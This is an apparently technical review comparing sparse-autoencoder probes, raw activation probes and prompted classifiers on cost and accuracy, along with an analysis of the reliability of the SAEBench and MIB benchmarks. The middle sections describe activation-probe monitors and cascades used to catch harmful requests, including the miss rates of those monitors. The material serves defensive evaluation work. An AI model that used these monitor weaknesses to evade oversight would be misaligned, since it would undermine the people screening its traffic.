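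The supervised methods in AxBench needed labelled examples instead. Wu and colleagues estimated that each example generated by GPT-4o-mini cost under 0.00006 dollars. At that price, 144 examples for one concept cost less than 0.9 cents, and examples for 16,000 concepts cost less than 139 dollars. The actual cost was probably lower, because Gemma wrote half of the examples and all the concepts shared those. These figures exclude the cost of running Gemma to collect activations and the researchers' time. If the 100,000-dollar dictionary saved only the cost of this data, it would break even at about 11.6 million concepts.

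Wu and colleagues trained difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 vectors for all 16,000 concepts, and they point out that users can add more without retraining the rest. However, somebody has to name each concept first, and the 16,000 names came from descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents. The shared dictionary's advantage is that it supplies candidates for open-ended discovery. In that setting, nobody knows in advance how many tasks the dictionary will serve, so we can't use the formula to determine whether it was worth training.

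### Compute per token

Once a method is in use, the compute needed for each query matters more. The table gives operations per token for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with each multiplication and each addition counted as one operation. The last row uses the rule of two operations per parameter, which leaves out part of the attention mechanism.

| Computation | Operations per token | Share of forward pass |
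|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw activation | about 7,000 | 0.00004% |
| 100 latents, computed separately | about 700,000 | 0.004% |
| All latents of a 16,000-latent SAE | about 120 million | 0.7% |
| All latents of a million-latent SAE | about 7.5 billion | 42% |
| Forward pass of the language model | about 18 billion | 100% |

The probe needs 3,584 multiplications and about as many additions, and an SAE encoder repeats them for every latent.

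As in the spam example, a probe on a few latents can often skip the rest of the encoder. Gemma Scope's SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own threshold $\theta_k$:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k, \qquad c_k = \begin{cases} z_k & \text{if } z_k > \theta_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value of latent $k$ depends only on its own weights and threshold, so a company can keep the 100 encoder rows its filter uses and delete the others.

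This doesn't work for TopK SAEs, which keep a latent's value only if it is among the $K$ largest on that token. The filter has to compute all million latents to determine whether one is in the top $K$. The full encoder also has to fit in memory beside the language model, and it takes 7.5 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

The added compute also depends on how the probe handles a whole text. A last-token probe encodes only one activation, so for an email of 1,000 tokens, even the full million-latent encoder adds only 0.04% to the compute needed to run the model. Max-pooling encodes all 1,000 activations and adds the full 42% if the SAE is a TopK SAE. The improvement that SAE probes got from pooling can therefore require a lot of extra compute or almost none, depending on the type of SAE.

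### Probes that reuse activations

Comparisons that ignore compute can also hide an advantage of interpretability methods. Companies often monitor a chat model by having a second language model read every conversation. A probe takes less compute because it can reuse the chat model's activations, so it may be the better choice even if it is slightly less accurate.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested this on conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B using synthetic examples, then tested them on six other datasets. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. They compared the probes with language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, which they either prompted or, for the smaller ones, fine-tuned on the same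 synthetic examples.

The best probes tested by McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Their attention-pooled probe computes two dot products per token over 8,192 entries, or about 33,000 operations. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion operations per token, almost 500,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues count half as many operations for the probe and so report a ratio of about a million, but a factor of two hardly matters at this scale.

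The estimate excludes training and the computation of the activations. Training a probe on saved activations took up to two hours on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model took about two hours on a faster one. Almost all of the saving therefore comes from queries, so a monitor that handled only a few thousand conversations would save little.

AUROC also doesn't show how much the methods differ at strict thresholds. With false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. If a million conversations included 1,000 high-stakes ones, both methods would raise about 10,000 false alarms, but the probe would catch 430 high-stakes conversations and the language model 550.

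A *cascade* combines the two by running the probe on every conversation and sending only some to the language model. The language model can't recover high-stakes conversations that the probe has dismissed, so the probe has to pass on many harmless ones too. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false alarm rate of 20 to 40% could be acceptable for this first stage. Because few conversations are high-stakes, the cascade would then use between 20 and 40% of the compute needed to run the language model on everything, which is a useful saving but far less than a millionfold. Their own cascades, which sent conversations with middling probe scores to the language model, typically matched a stronger language model with a third to a half of its compute.

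McKenzie and colleagues left out two comparisons. First, they improved the probes by training them on a few examples from the test settings, but did not fine-tune any language model on those examples. The improved probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Second, they assumed that this model would have to process each conversation again to classify it. If the question came at the end of the conversation, the model could reuse its earlier computation and process only the question. For a 50-token question after a 1,000-token conversation, this would cut the computation by a factor of about 21. The probe would still need far less computation, but McKenzie and colleagues say it is unclear how putting the question last would affect accuracy.

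In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic used stronger baselines. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to detect requests for help with biological weapons, and compared them with four smaller language models from the same family, all fine-tuned on the same data. They scored each method by its average detection rate at false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. Each tenfold range had equal weight, so the score emphasised the low false alarm rates at which McKenzie's probes had fallen behind.

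The two best probes scored between a classifier that adds 2% to the main model's compute and one that adds 9%. One of these probes took a running average of the scores on successive tokens. The other used the activation at the end of an added question about whether the prompt was harmful, and processing that question added about 3% to the main model's compute. A probe on the average activation across the whole text scored below even the smallest classifier, so reusing activations doesn't guarantee a good result.

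The Anthropic team also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, which performed about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% to inference compute. The retrained layer isn't an interpretability method, but it saves compute by reusing the model's existing computation, so the saving doesn't depend on interpreting the activations.

The researchers estimate the compute used by the running-average probe at 0.1% and by the retrained layer at 4.25%, but call both figures illustrative because the model's architecture is confidential. They also acknowledge that longer training might have improved the smaller classifiers.

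Anthropic later used probes in a system for checking real traffic. According to *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's earlier classifiers added 23.7% to compute costs, and the new two-stage system adds about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the new system, reports a 40-fold reduction relative to a different baseline. The system combines linear probes with separate classifiers, so neither figure measures the saving from the probes alone.

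### Probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rivals are three Gemini models that read each request with a detection prompt. The researchers report a weighted test error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack:

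| Classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% |
| Best probe trained only on short prompts | 2.50% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% |
| Linear probe on the average activation | 6.18% |

Kramár and colleagues write that their best short-prompt probe outperforms all the language models, but Flash and Pro do better in this table. The differences are small and the margins of error are wide, so "comparable", which they use elsewhere, is a fairer description. A near-tie is still a strong result because the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

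The selected probe and Flash differ more on some kinds of input than they do on average. The probe missed 26% of harmful conversations that developed over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. For harmful requests inside very long prompts, the probe missed 3% and Flash missed 6%. A company's choice might therefore depend on which kind of input it receives more often.

The probes had the larger tuning budget. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical start, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, with a median improvement of 0.3. They also set each probe's threshold to minimise the weighted error on validation data, whereas the prompted models answered yes or no. They used an automatic search to try about 2,500 further probe designs. For the language models, they tried eight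 other prompts and found no significant improvement. The comparison left out a small language model fine-tuned on the same data, the kind that had competed with the probes at Anthropic.

Training can also take more resources than operation counts suggest. The long-prompt probe was trained on prompts of up to a million tokens, whose activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. Moving them in and out meant that training took 22 times the resources needed for short prompts, yet the probe's error was only 0.12 points lower than that of the best short-prompt probe. The researchers instead redesigned the probe to look for the highest-scoring stretch of text, so that harmless text around it couldn't dilute the signal.

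They also built a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts to Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error again overlapped. In one version, 8% of the prompts went to Flash. If those prompts were of average length, this would cost about a twelfth as much as sending every prompt, so the fiftyfold saving requires either a different threshold or shorter prompts among those sent to Flash.

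These findings informed probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini. However, the error rates in the table come from test sets. They are also for probes on raw activations, so they support reusing activations but are not evidence for or against SAEs.

### SAE probes at Rakuten

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built SAE probes for the Japanese technology group Rakuten. The probes detect names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten can remove this personal data before further processing. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which Goodfire wrote with Rakuten staff, calls this the first known use of SAEs by a company to guard a language model.

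For privacy reasons, the team trained the probes on synthetic messages and then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. The SAE probe found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, including attention probes, contrary to most earlier classification results. Goodfire suggests that the difference might come from the larger shift between training and test data, the smaller dictionary, the Japanese text or the need to classify individual tokens. On English data alone, the probe on raw activations did better.

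Goodfire reports that prompted language models with similar accuracy cost between 10 times (GPT-5 Mini) and 500 times (Claude Opus 4.1) as much as the SAE probe. A Goodfire marketing page gives the range as 15 to 500 times. The saving also applies to raw probes, so it isn't a reason to prefer SAEs.

The probe reads activations from a separate "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs only for this purpose, so its compute counts as part of running the probe. A full pass takes about 16 billion operations per token. The SAE encoder, with 32,768 latents, adds another 270 million, or less than 2%. Goodfire applies a TopK rule when the probe is running, so it has to compute every latent. The SAE is a BatchTopK SAE, a type that usually switches to fixed thresholds after training. With fixed thresholds, it could skip the latents that the probe doesn't use, but this would hardly lower the total because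 the encoder is so small.

The same Llama model had an F1 score of 51% when the researchers prompted it to find personal data, compared with 96% for the SAE probe. But prompting a small model is a weak baseline for a method trained on labelled examples. The researchers also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the task. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe's recall when a detection had to mark the exact words, and did better when marking half of them was enough.

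DeBERTa is missing from the cost comparison, though it was probably the cheapest of the accurate methods. A version with 300 million parameters, for example, would need about 0.6 billion operations per token, roughly 1/27 as many as the sidecar. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is better in some settings, but argues that a company can add new probes to the same sidecar at almost no cost and without affecting those already running.

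The sidecar's compute is then shared across tasks, like $F$, except that the company uses it on every token. If each new task otherwise required its own 300-million-parameter model, the sidecar would use the same compute as the separate models at about 27 tasks. The probe reads layer 12 of 32, so a sidecar that stopped there would match them at about 10. A company that only wants to remove personal data would have far fewer tasks than either number.

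### What production traffic cannot measure

Companies rarely know how many harmful messages a deployed classifier misses, because nobody labels ordinary traffic. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier misses a tenth of those. Reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged messages to find one miss. Companies therefore measure detection on test sets, where harmful examples are common, and use production traffic mainly to count alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its system refused 0.05% of requests in production. False alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of requests, but the low rate isn't evidence that the system detects harmful requests, because a classifier that never raised an alarm would have a rate of zero.

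Deployment shows that a company found a method good enough for the price, and that the method works with real infrastructure and traffic. It doesn't show that the method was the best available, because the company usually runs only the system it chose. DeBERTa could have been cheaper and equally accurate, and Rakuten might still have chosen probes because it wanted to be able to add more later.

The developers of these systems also measured their own work, and some have products to sell. Companies have less reason to write about probes they abandoned, so the number of reported successes is weak evidence of how often such projects succeed. Outsiders can check McKenzie and colleagues' cost estimates, because the models are public and the paper gives its formulas, but not Anthropic's, which depend on details the company keeps confidential.

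## SAEBench and other shared benchmarks: what they standardize and how reliable they are

In most of the comparisons so far, the researchers who ran a test had also designed it. A shared benchmark leaves them far fewer choices by fixing the tasks, data and scoring in advance. SAEBench, released in December 2024, has become the usual benchmark for SAEs. It scores each SAE on eight metrics and includes more than 200 trained SAEs for comparison (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025).

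SAEBench trained seven SAE designs: the original ReLU SAE and six later ones (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-annealing and Matryoshka). Each design comes in three dictionary sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and six target levels of sparsity, from 20 to 640 latents active per token. The activations come from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia 160M. Every SAE processed the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size. Running all the tests on one SAE takes just under two hours on a consumer graphics card.

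With so much held constant, differences in score should come from the design, but a shared learning rate may suit some designs better than others, just as any shared weight decay puts either Lion or AdamW at a disadvantage. The SAEs also had equal amounts of training data, so the larger dictionaries took more compute.

### The eight metrics

| Metric | What it tests | Comparison with something other than an SAE |
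|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation | PCA |
| Automated interpretation | How well a description predicts which passages activate a latent | PCA, neurons, single activation entries |
| Sparse probing | How well one, two or five latents classify text | PCA, the same number of activation entries |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a general concept misses cases that a narrower latent has taken over | PCA |
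| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact and leaves others alone | PCA, a supervised method |
| Unlearning | How much hazardous biology the model loses while keeping 99% of its accuracy elsewhere | PCA |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents removes a classifier's bias | PCA, a classifier trained without the bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's probe | PCA |

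For the PCA (principal component analysis) baseline, Karvonen and colleagues treat the principal components of the activations as if they were latents.

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as picking out the nurses in a set of short biographies. The researchers take 4,000 biographies for training and 1,000 for testing, and cut each to 128 tokens. They run the SAE on every token and average each latent's values over the text. As in the spam example, they keep the $K$ latents whose averages differ most between the classes and fit a logistic regression to them. They then measure its accuracy on the test biographies. With $K = 1$ the classifier is little more than a threshold on one latent, so a high score means a single latent nearly matches the concept.

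SCR starts from a deliberately biased classifier. The researchers train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it can rely on gender as easily as on profession. They train a second probe to predict gender and use it to find the set $L$ of latents that contribute most to that prediction. They then subtract those latents from each activation:

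$$x' = x - \sum_{k \in L} c_k f_k$$

Finally, they apply the biased classifier, unchanged, to the edited activations of a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the edit restores:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. Suppose the biased classifier gets 60% of the balanced set right, the ceiling is 95%, and removing 20 latents raises accuracy to 74%. The score is then (74 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.40. The score could be low because other latents also carry information about gender, or because the 20 removed latents also carry information about profession.

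### The Matryoshka result

Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, the usual goal of new SAE designs, didn't reliably carry over to their other metrics. Their main example is the Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first part of its dictionary, then a larger part, then all of it. With prefix sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$, training minimises

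$$\sum_i \Big\lVert x - \sum_{k \le m_i} c_k f_k \Big\rVert^2$$

The early latents have to work without the later ones, which encourages them to learn general concepts. This counteracts *feature absorption*. An ordinary SAE can learn "pig" and "mammal, except pigs" instead of "pig" and "mammal", so that one fewer latent is active when a text mentions a pig. The mammal latent then looks right on most texts but doesn't activate on texts about pigs.

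Matryoshka came fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction when fewer than 100 latents were active. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents, it was best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues report that it led by 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR. Most designs got worse at SCR with larger dictionaries, but Matryoshka generally improved.

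Matryoshka SAEs were often not the best design when more than 200 latents were active, and their advantage on SCR didn't appear in Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues describe their finding as one about "practical performance", but they also describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic tests. Unlearning, the metric closest to something a company might want, is not among the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best. The evidence therefore supports the claim that reconstruction is a poor guide to a dictionary's other properties more strongly than the claim that Matryoshka SAEs are more useful in practice.

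### Ranking SAEs against each other

SAEBench can show that one SAE is better than another even when neither is worth using. Suppose seven SAE designs score between 0.70 and 0.78 on a classification task and an ordinary probe scores 0.94. The benchmark would rank the seven correctly, but a user with labeled data should still choose the probe. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, but keep those tasks because they help to compare SAEs.

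The baselines in the table are mostly weak. In sparse probing, all the SAEs beat a probe restricted to the same number of individual activation entries, which scored 0.65 with Gemma, but a user has no reason to restrict a raw probe to so few entries. SCR has no baseline that removes the bias in another way, such as subtracting a difference-in-means direction for gender. The unlearning test copies the method of Farrell and colleagues but omits RMU, the fine-tuning method they had compared it with.

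RAVEL has the strongest baseline, a supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues trained to find the directions for each fact. It scored 0.87, and a public Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents later scored 0.71 on the same test. The supervised method trained for ten passes over the data, while the mask that selects latents trained for two. Karvonen and colleagues gave the supervised method more passes because it has more parameters to learn, but they did not report how the mask scores after ten.

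### MIB: SAEs beside supervised methods and neurons

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares different kinds of interpretability method. One of its two tracks tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. In one task, the model reads that a box is brown and must pick "brown" from four lettered colours. The answer might be D in one version of the question, for example, and B in a second version that lists the colours in another order. The researcher runs the model on both versions, converts an activation from each into features, and copies the features that supposedly encode the answer's position from the second version into the first. If those features do encode it, the model should now answer B to the first version.

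The features can be SAE latents, individual entries of the activation (which Mueller and colleagues call neurons), or directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns from examples which directions have the intended effect when swapped. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than neurons.

DAS has an advantage because it trains on the effect that the benchmark measures. Its win therefore shows how much room SAE features leave for improvement, but not which method to use when there are no examples of that effect to train on. The tie with neurons is worse for SAEs, because neurons need no training. It also contrasts with SAEBench, where latents were easier to describe than neurons and better than single activation entries at classifying text. Latents may be better than neurons for reading a model without being better for editing it.

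Mueller and colleagues also tried to make their benchmark hard to tune for. They deliberately chose two extensively studied tasks and two less studied ones, so that progress on the familiar tasks would have to carry over to the others. Developers can use a public test set while working on a method, but the leaderboard scores the method on a private one. For the task of identifying who received an object in a sentence, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public sets.

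The other track asks for a *circuit*, the smallest part of a model that can do a task by itself. Researchers usually choose a cut-off for how important a component must be to count, and that choice can affect which method looks best. MIB removes it by testing circuits of many sizes. If $f(k)$ is the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the connections reproduces, one of the two scores is

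$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk$$

and zero is best. The second score is the area under $f(k)$ itself, which rewards components that help the model with the task.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition that used MIB. Only four teams took part, and they submitted ten methods in total. Just one team entered the track on variables, and it improved the results considerably with methods that included non-linear ways of turning activations into features.

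The circuit results show why it matters to run every method on the same tasks. One new method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2, level with the best. On the same task with a small Qwen model, it scored 0.57, while older methods scored as low as 0.01 and random circuits scored 0.72. A paper that tested only GPT-2 could have presented this method as one of the best. But the competition didn't require teams to enter every combination of model and task, and this method has scores for only three or four of the eleven combinations.

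### Chanin's audit: repeating the evaluation

A standard benchmark can still be noisy or measure the wrong thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had co-written SAEBench, checked six of its evaluations. One of the six is *sae-probes*, a later addition that runs sparse probing on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights for each task.

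In the simplest check, Chanin evaluated one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the five scores is noise. The amount of noise determines the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single evaluation of each can reliably detect.

Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the scores of two equally good SAEs, each with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference $X_A - X_B$ has mean zero and variance $2\sigma^2$. Nobody knows $\sigma$, so we replace it with $s$, the standard deviation of the five repeated scores. The ratio

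$$\frac{X_A - X_B}{s\sqrt{2}}$$

then follows a $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which lies between −2.776 and 2.776 with probability 95%. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

If $\sigma$ were known exactly, the multiplier would be only 2.77. The rest is the price of estimating the noise from five runs.

| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
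|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For one-latent sparse probing, the smallest reliable difference between single runs is 3.93 × 0.009, or 0.035. Chanin also evaluated a smaller Gemma Scope dictionary for the same layer, which averaged 0.756. Its lead of 0.034 would be just too small to be reliable with one run of each dictionary. Averaging five runs of each lowers the threshold to about 1.5$s$, or 0.013, by Chanin's formula, which makes the lead reliable. (The paper states about 1.0$s$ for five runs and 1.6$s$ for three, but its formula gives 1.5$s$ and 2.3$s$.) For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger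 than the score.

The thresholds are approximate. The smaller dictionary's scores varied by only 0.004, which would give a threshold of 0.016. The thresholds also apply to two particular dictionaries rather than two designs, because the five repeated evaluations don't include the variation from training the same design again from a new random start.

### Dictionaries with known features

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still be unrelated to quality. To test for this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions. Two-thirds of the features form trees. Within a tree, a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. A few features are common and most are rare, as one would expect of concepts in text.

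Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations, each with 4,096 latents. To measure their true quality, the audit pairs each latent with a different known feature and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. A good metric should rank the 35 SAEs in roughly the same order as this average does. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

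| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, although with 16 latents nearly every SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, which left little difference by which to rank them. With 500 latents, TPP's correlation rose to 0.71 on features that the dictionaries were too small to learn. TPP should have been uninformative on those features, so its otherwise acceptable results with 500 latents are doubtful.

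SCR tends to rank better dictionaries lower when 500 latents are removed. When 10 are removed, it correlates with dictionary quality almost as well as one-latent probing does, but it scored a perfect dictionary, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin also argues against trusting SCR because its correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when the artificial data changed slightly. This evidence is weaker because each altered dataset had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items has a standard deviation of 0.5 even when there is no relation.

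### Following SAEs through training

For the remaining test, Chanin saved checkpoints of SAEs during training and evaluated each one. Four of the SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, had 50 or 100 active latents and trained on 1.5 billion tokens of text. Reconstruction, sparse probing and automated interpretation improved steadily during training, but SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when the evaluation removed 50 or more latents. With 10 removed, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. With 20 removed, the setting Karvonen and colleagues had reported, SCR fell for the same two SAEs and TPP fell for one of the four.

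Chanin concludes that a metric that declines during training must be measuring something other than quality. That assumes training improves every aspect of a dictionary, which may not be true. As an SAE trains, it might split a concept such as gender across more latents, so that removing a fixed number of them removes less of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues suggested that such splitting might explain why SCR declines in larger dictionaries. If they are right, a falling score could be accurate. It is harder to argue that the perfect dictionary's low score is accurate, and together the two results support Chanin's advice to stop using SCR and TPP. Two of Matryoshka's five wins in SAEBench were on these metrics.

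Developers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, which differed only in how many parts of the dictionary had to reconstruct the activation at each step. Each variant had three training runs from different random starts. For each of 34 scores, Chanin split the variance into differences between variants, between runs of one variant, and between checkpoints of one run:

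$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{run}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share of the variance exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand runs. In the actual results, it exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 scores. Four of these measure reconstruction or how many latents are used at all, and the other three are RAVEL and sae-probes with one and five latents. For ordinary one-latent sparse probing, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the random start for 71%, and a different variant scored best in each of the three starts.

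The four variants may have been about equally good, in which case a metric should not separate them. Chanin has no independent measure of their quality, so the test can't distinguish an insensitive metric from a true tie. But the test does show that a developer who trained each variant once and picked the one with the highest score would mostly be picking a lucky initialization.

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable metric overall and credits its larger collection of datasets and its tuned penalty. The older version's five datasets already contained 35 tasks, so the number of tasks only about tripled, to 113. If noise were independent across tasks, that increase would reduce it by a factor of only 1.8, but with one latent it fell about ninefold. The tuned penalty or the greater variety of datasets probably accounts for much of the remaining reduction. The improvement also varies by model,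 and on a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B the two versions were equally noisy with one latent.

The sae-probes score is reliable, but it doesn't test the directions of an SAE's latents. When Chanin shuffled a dictionary's directions among its latents and left their activation values unchanged, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A high sae-probes score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary's directions are useful for steering.

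### What moves automated-interpretation scores

In Chanin's repeated evaluations, the automated-interpretation score hardly varied, partly because SAEBench fixes nearly all of the evaluation setup. GPT-4o-mini describes 1,000 latents and then predicts, for each one, which of 14 passages activate it. Ten of these passages are random, so a judge that always answered "none" would be right about 71% of the time. A score of 0.84 is therefore a little under halfway between that baseline and a perfect score.

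Other researchers use different texts, judges and scoring rules. To test how much these choices matter, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four factors one at a time in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. These were the text collection, the random draw of passages that activate a latent, the model that writes the description, and the description's wording. They also compared SAEs of different designs. They ran these tests on two language models with four scoring methods, including *detection* (the kind SAEBench uses), fuzzing, and the older method of predicting how active a latent will be on each token.

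For every scoring method and both models, the four choices together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE's design did. Comparing the sum of four sources with one favours that result, but a single choice often accounted for more than the design too. For token-by-token prediction on Pythia 160M, the draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on the larger model, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

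The researchers also measured how consistently latents kept their scores relative to one another, using the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance due to lasting differences between latents. For detection, the correlation was at least 0.82 when they reworded the descriptions and at least 0.75 when they changed the model that wrote them. It dropped to 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on the larger model when they drew new passages. Under most scoring methods, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as expected by chance, so picking the most interpretable latents for steering from one draw is close to picking at random. Fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues had used on random networks, was unreliable under every change.

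This is compatible with Chanin's finding that the score hardly varies, because Chanin looked at averages over 1,000 latents, in which independent errors mostly cancel. But averaging can't remove an effect that shifts the scores of all the latents in the same direction. On Pythia, the mean score for token-by-token prediction ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text, so two papers that used different texts could report very different scores for the same SAE. The mean for detection varied much less, from 0.66 to 0.69.

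Each test covered only 100 to 267 latents. Some instability across texts may be genuine, since a latent for programming would rarely activate on Wikipedia, but scores also disagreed between two similar collections of web text. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the texts, how they sampled passages, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability.

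### Tuning for the benchmark

SAEBench's default settings prevent developers from giving a rival a worse data split or choosing a more favorable set of biographies, but they don't limit what developers do before the evaluation. A developer may try dozens of versions of a new design and compare the best one with public SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained with a single learning rate. If twenty versions are equally good, evaluation noise alone will raise the highest one-latent probing score above the average by about 0.017 (1.87 × 0.009). Differences between training runs would add to that.

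The developer also decides which results to emphasise. SCR alone has six settings for the number of removed latents, and each can give a different winner. Karvonen and colleagues don't combine the eight metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary, but publishing them separately makes it easier to find one on which a new design wins. They recommend training each design at several levels of sparsity, which makes an isolated lucky result easier to spot.

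Once developers tune for a metric, a higher score may no longer mean a better SAE. This had already happened with reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent and explain nothing about the model. The same could happen with SAEBench's own metrics. If Chanin's results on artificial data carry over to real models, a developer who repeatedly adjusted a design to raise SCR with 500 latents removed would tend to end up with a worse dictionary.

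MIB's private test set keeps developers from tuning directly on the test examples, but each submission returns a score, so a team that submitted many times could gradually tune to the private set. The private set also doesn't protect against a flawed metric, because a method that exploits the flaw will do so on private examples too. One safeguard is to test the finished method on a task its developers didn't use while building it, with an ordinary probe or prompt as a baseline.

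## What a survey of 138 studies shows about matching comparisons

SAEBench and MIB test every method on the same data with the same scoring. Most papers on SAEs set their own conditions, so anyone who compares two of them has to work out what differed besides the method. Lamsiyah and colleagues tried to do this for 138 studies of SAEs in language processing. They argue that studies often reach different conclusions because the methods had different goals, were compared with different alternatives or used different information.

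### How the researchers chose and coded the studies

The survey began with searches of Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology (a library of papers on language processing), mainly for work from 2024 to 2026. These produced 199 records. Merging five pairs of duplicate or overlapping versions left 194, and 138 of those passed checks of scope and sources.

For each study, the survey recorded the dictionary's design, how the study used the dictionary's latents (to describe, predict, trace a computation or edit) and the kind of language task. One study can have several labels. The survey also recorded details such as the model, the layer and the information used to select latents.

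A missing label means only that Lamsiyah and colleagues did not extract that kind of contribution from a study, and they warn that the counts can't show which experiments the field lacks. For example, the studies that changed how an SAE allocates its active latents have eight entries under describing and none under predicting or editing, but someone may still have tested those designs on a task.

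### No count of weak baselines

Lamsiyah and colleagues do not count how many of the 138 studies lacked a strong baseline. They discuss baselines case by case in their appendices and describe their numerical examples as illustrations, not a representative sample. They also found that *CLaS-Bench* gives the SAE method's best strength as 5 in one place and 15 in another. If 5 is right, the chosen strength was not at the edge of the range tested, although the chosen layer still was.

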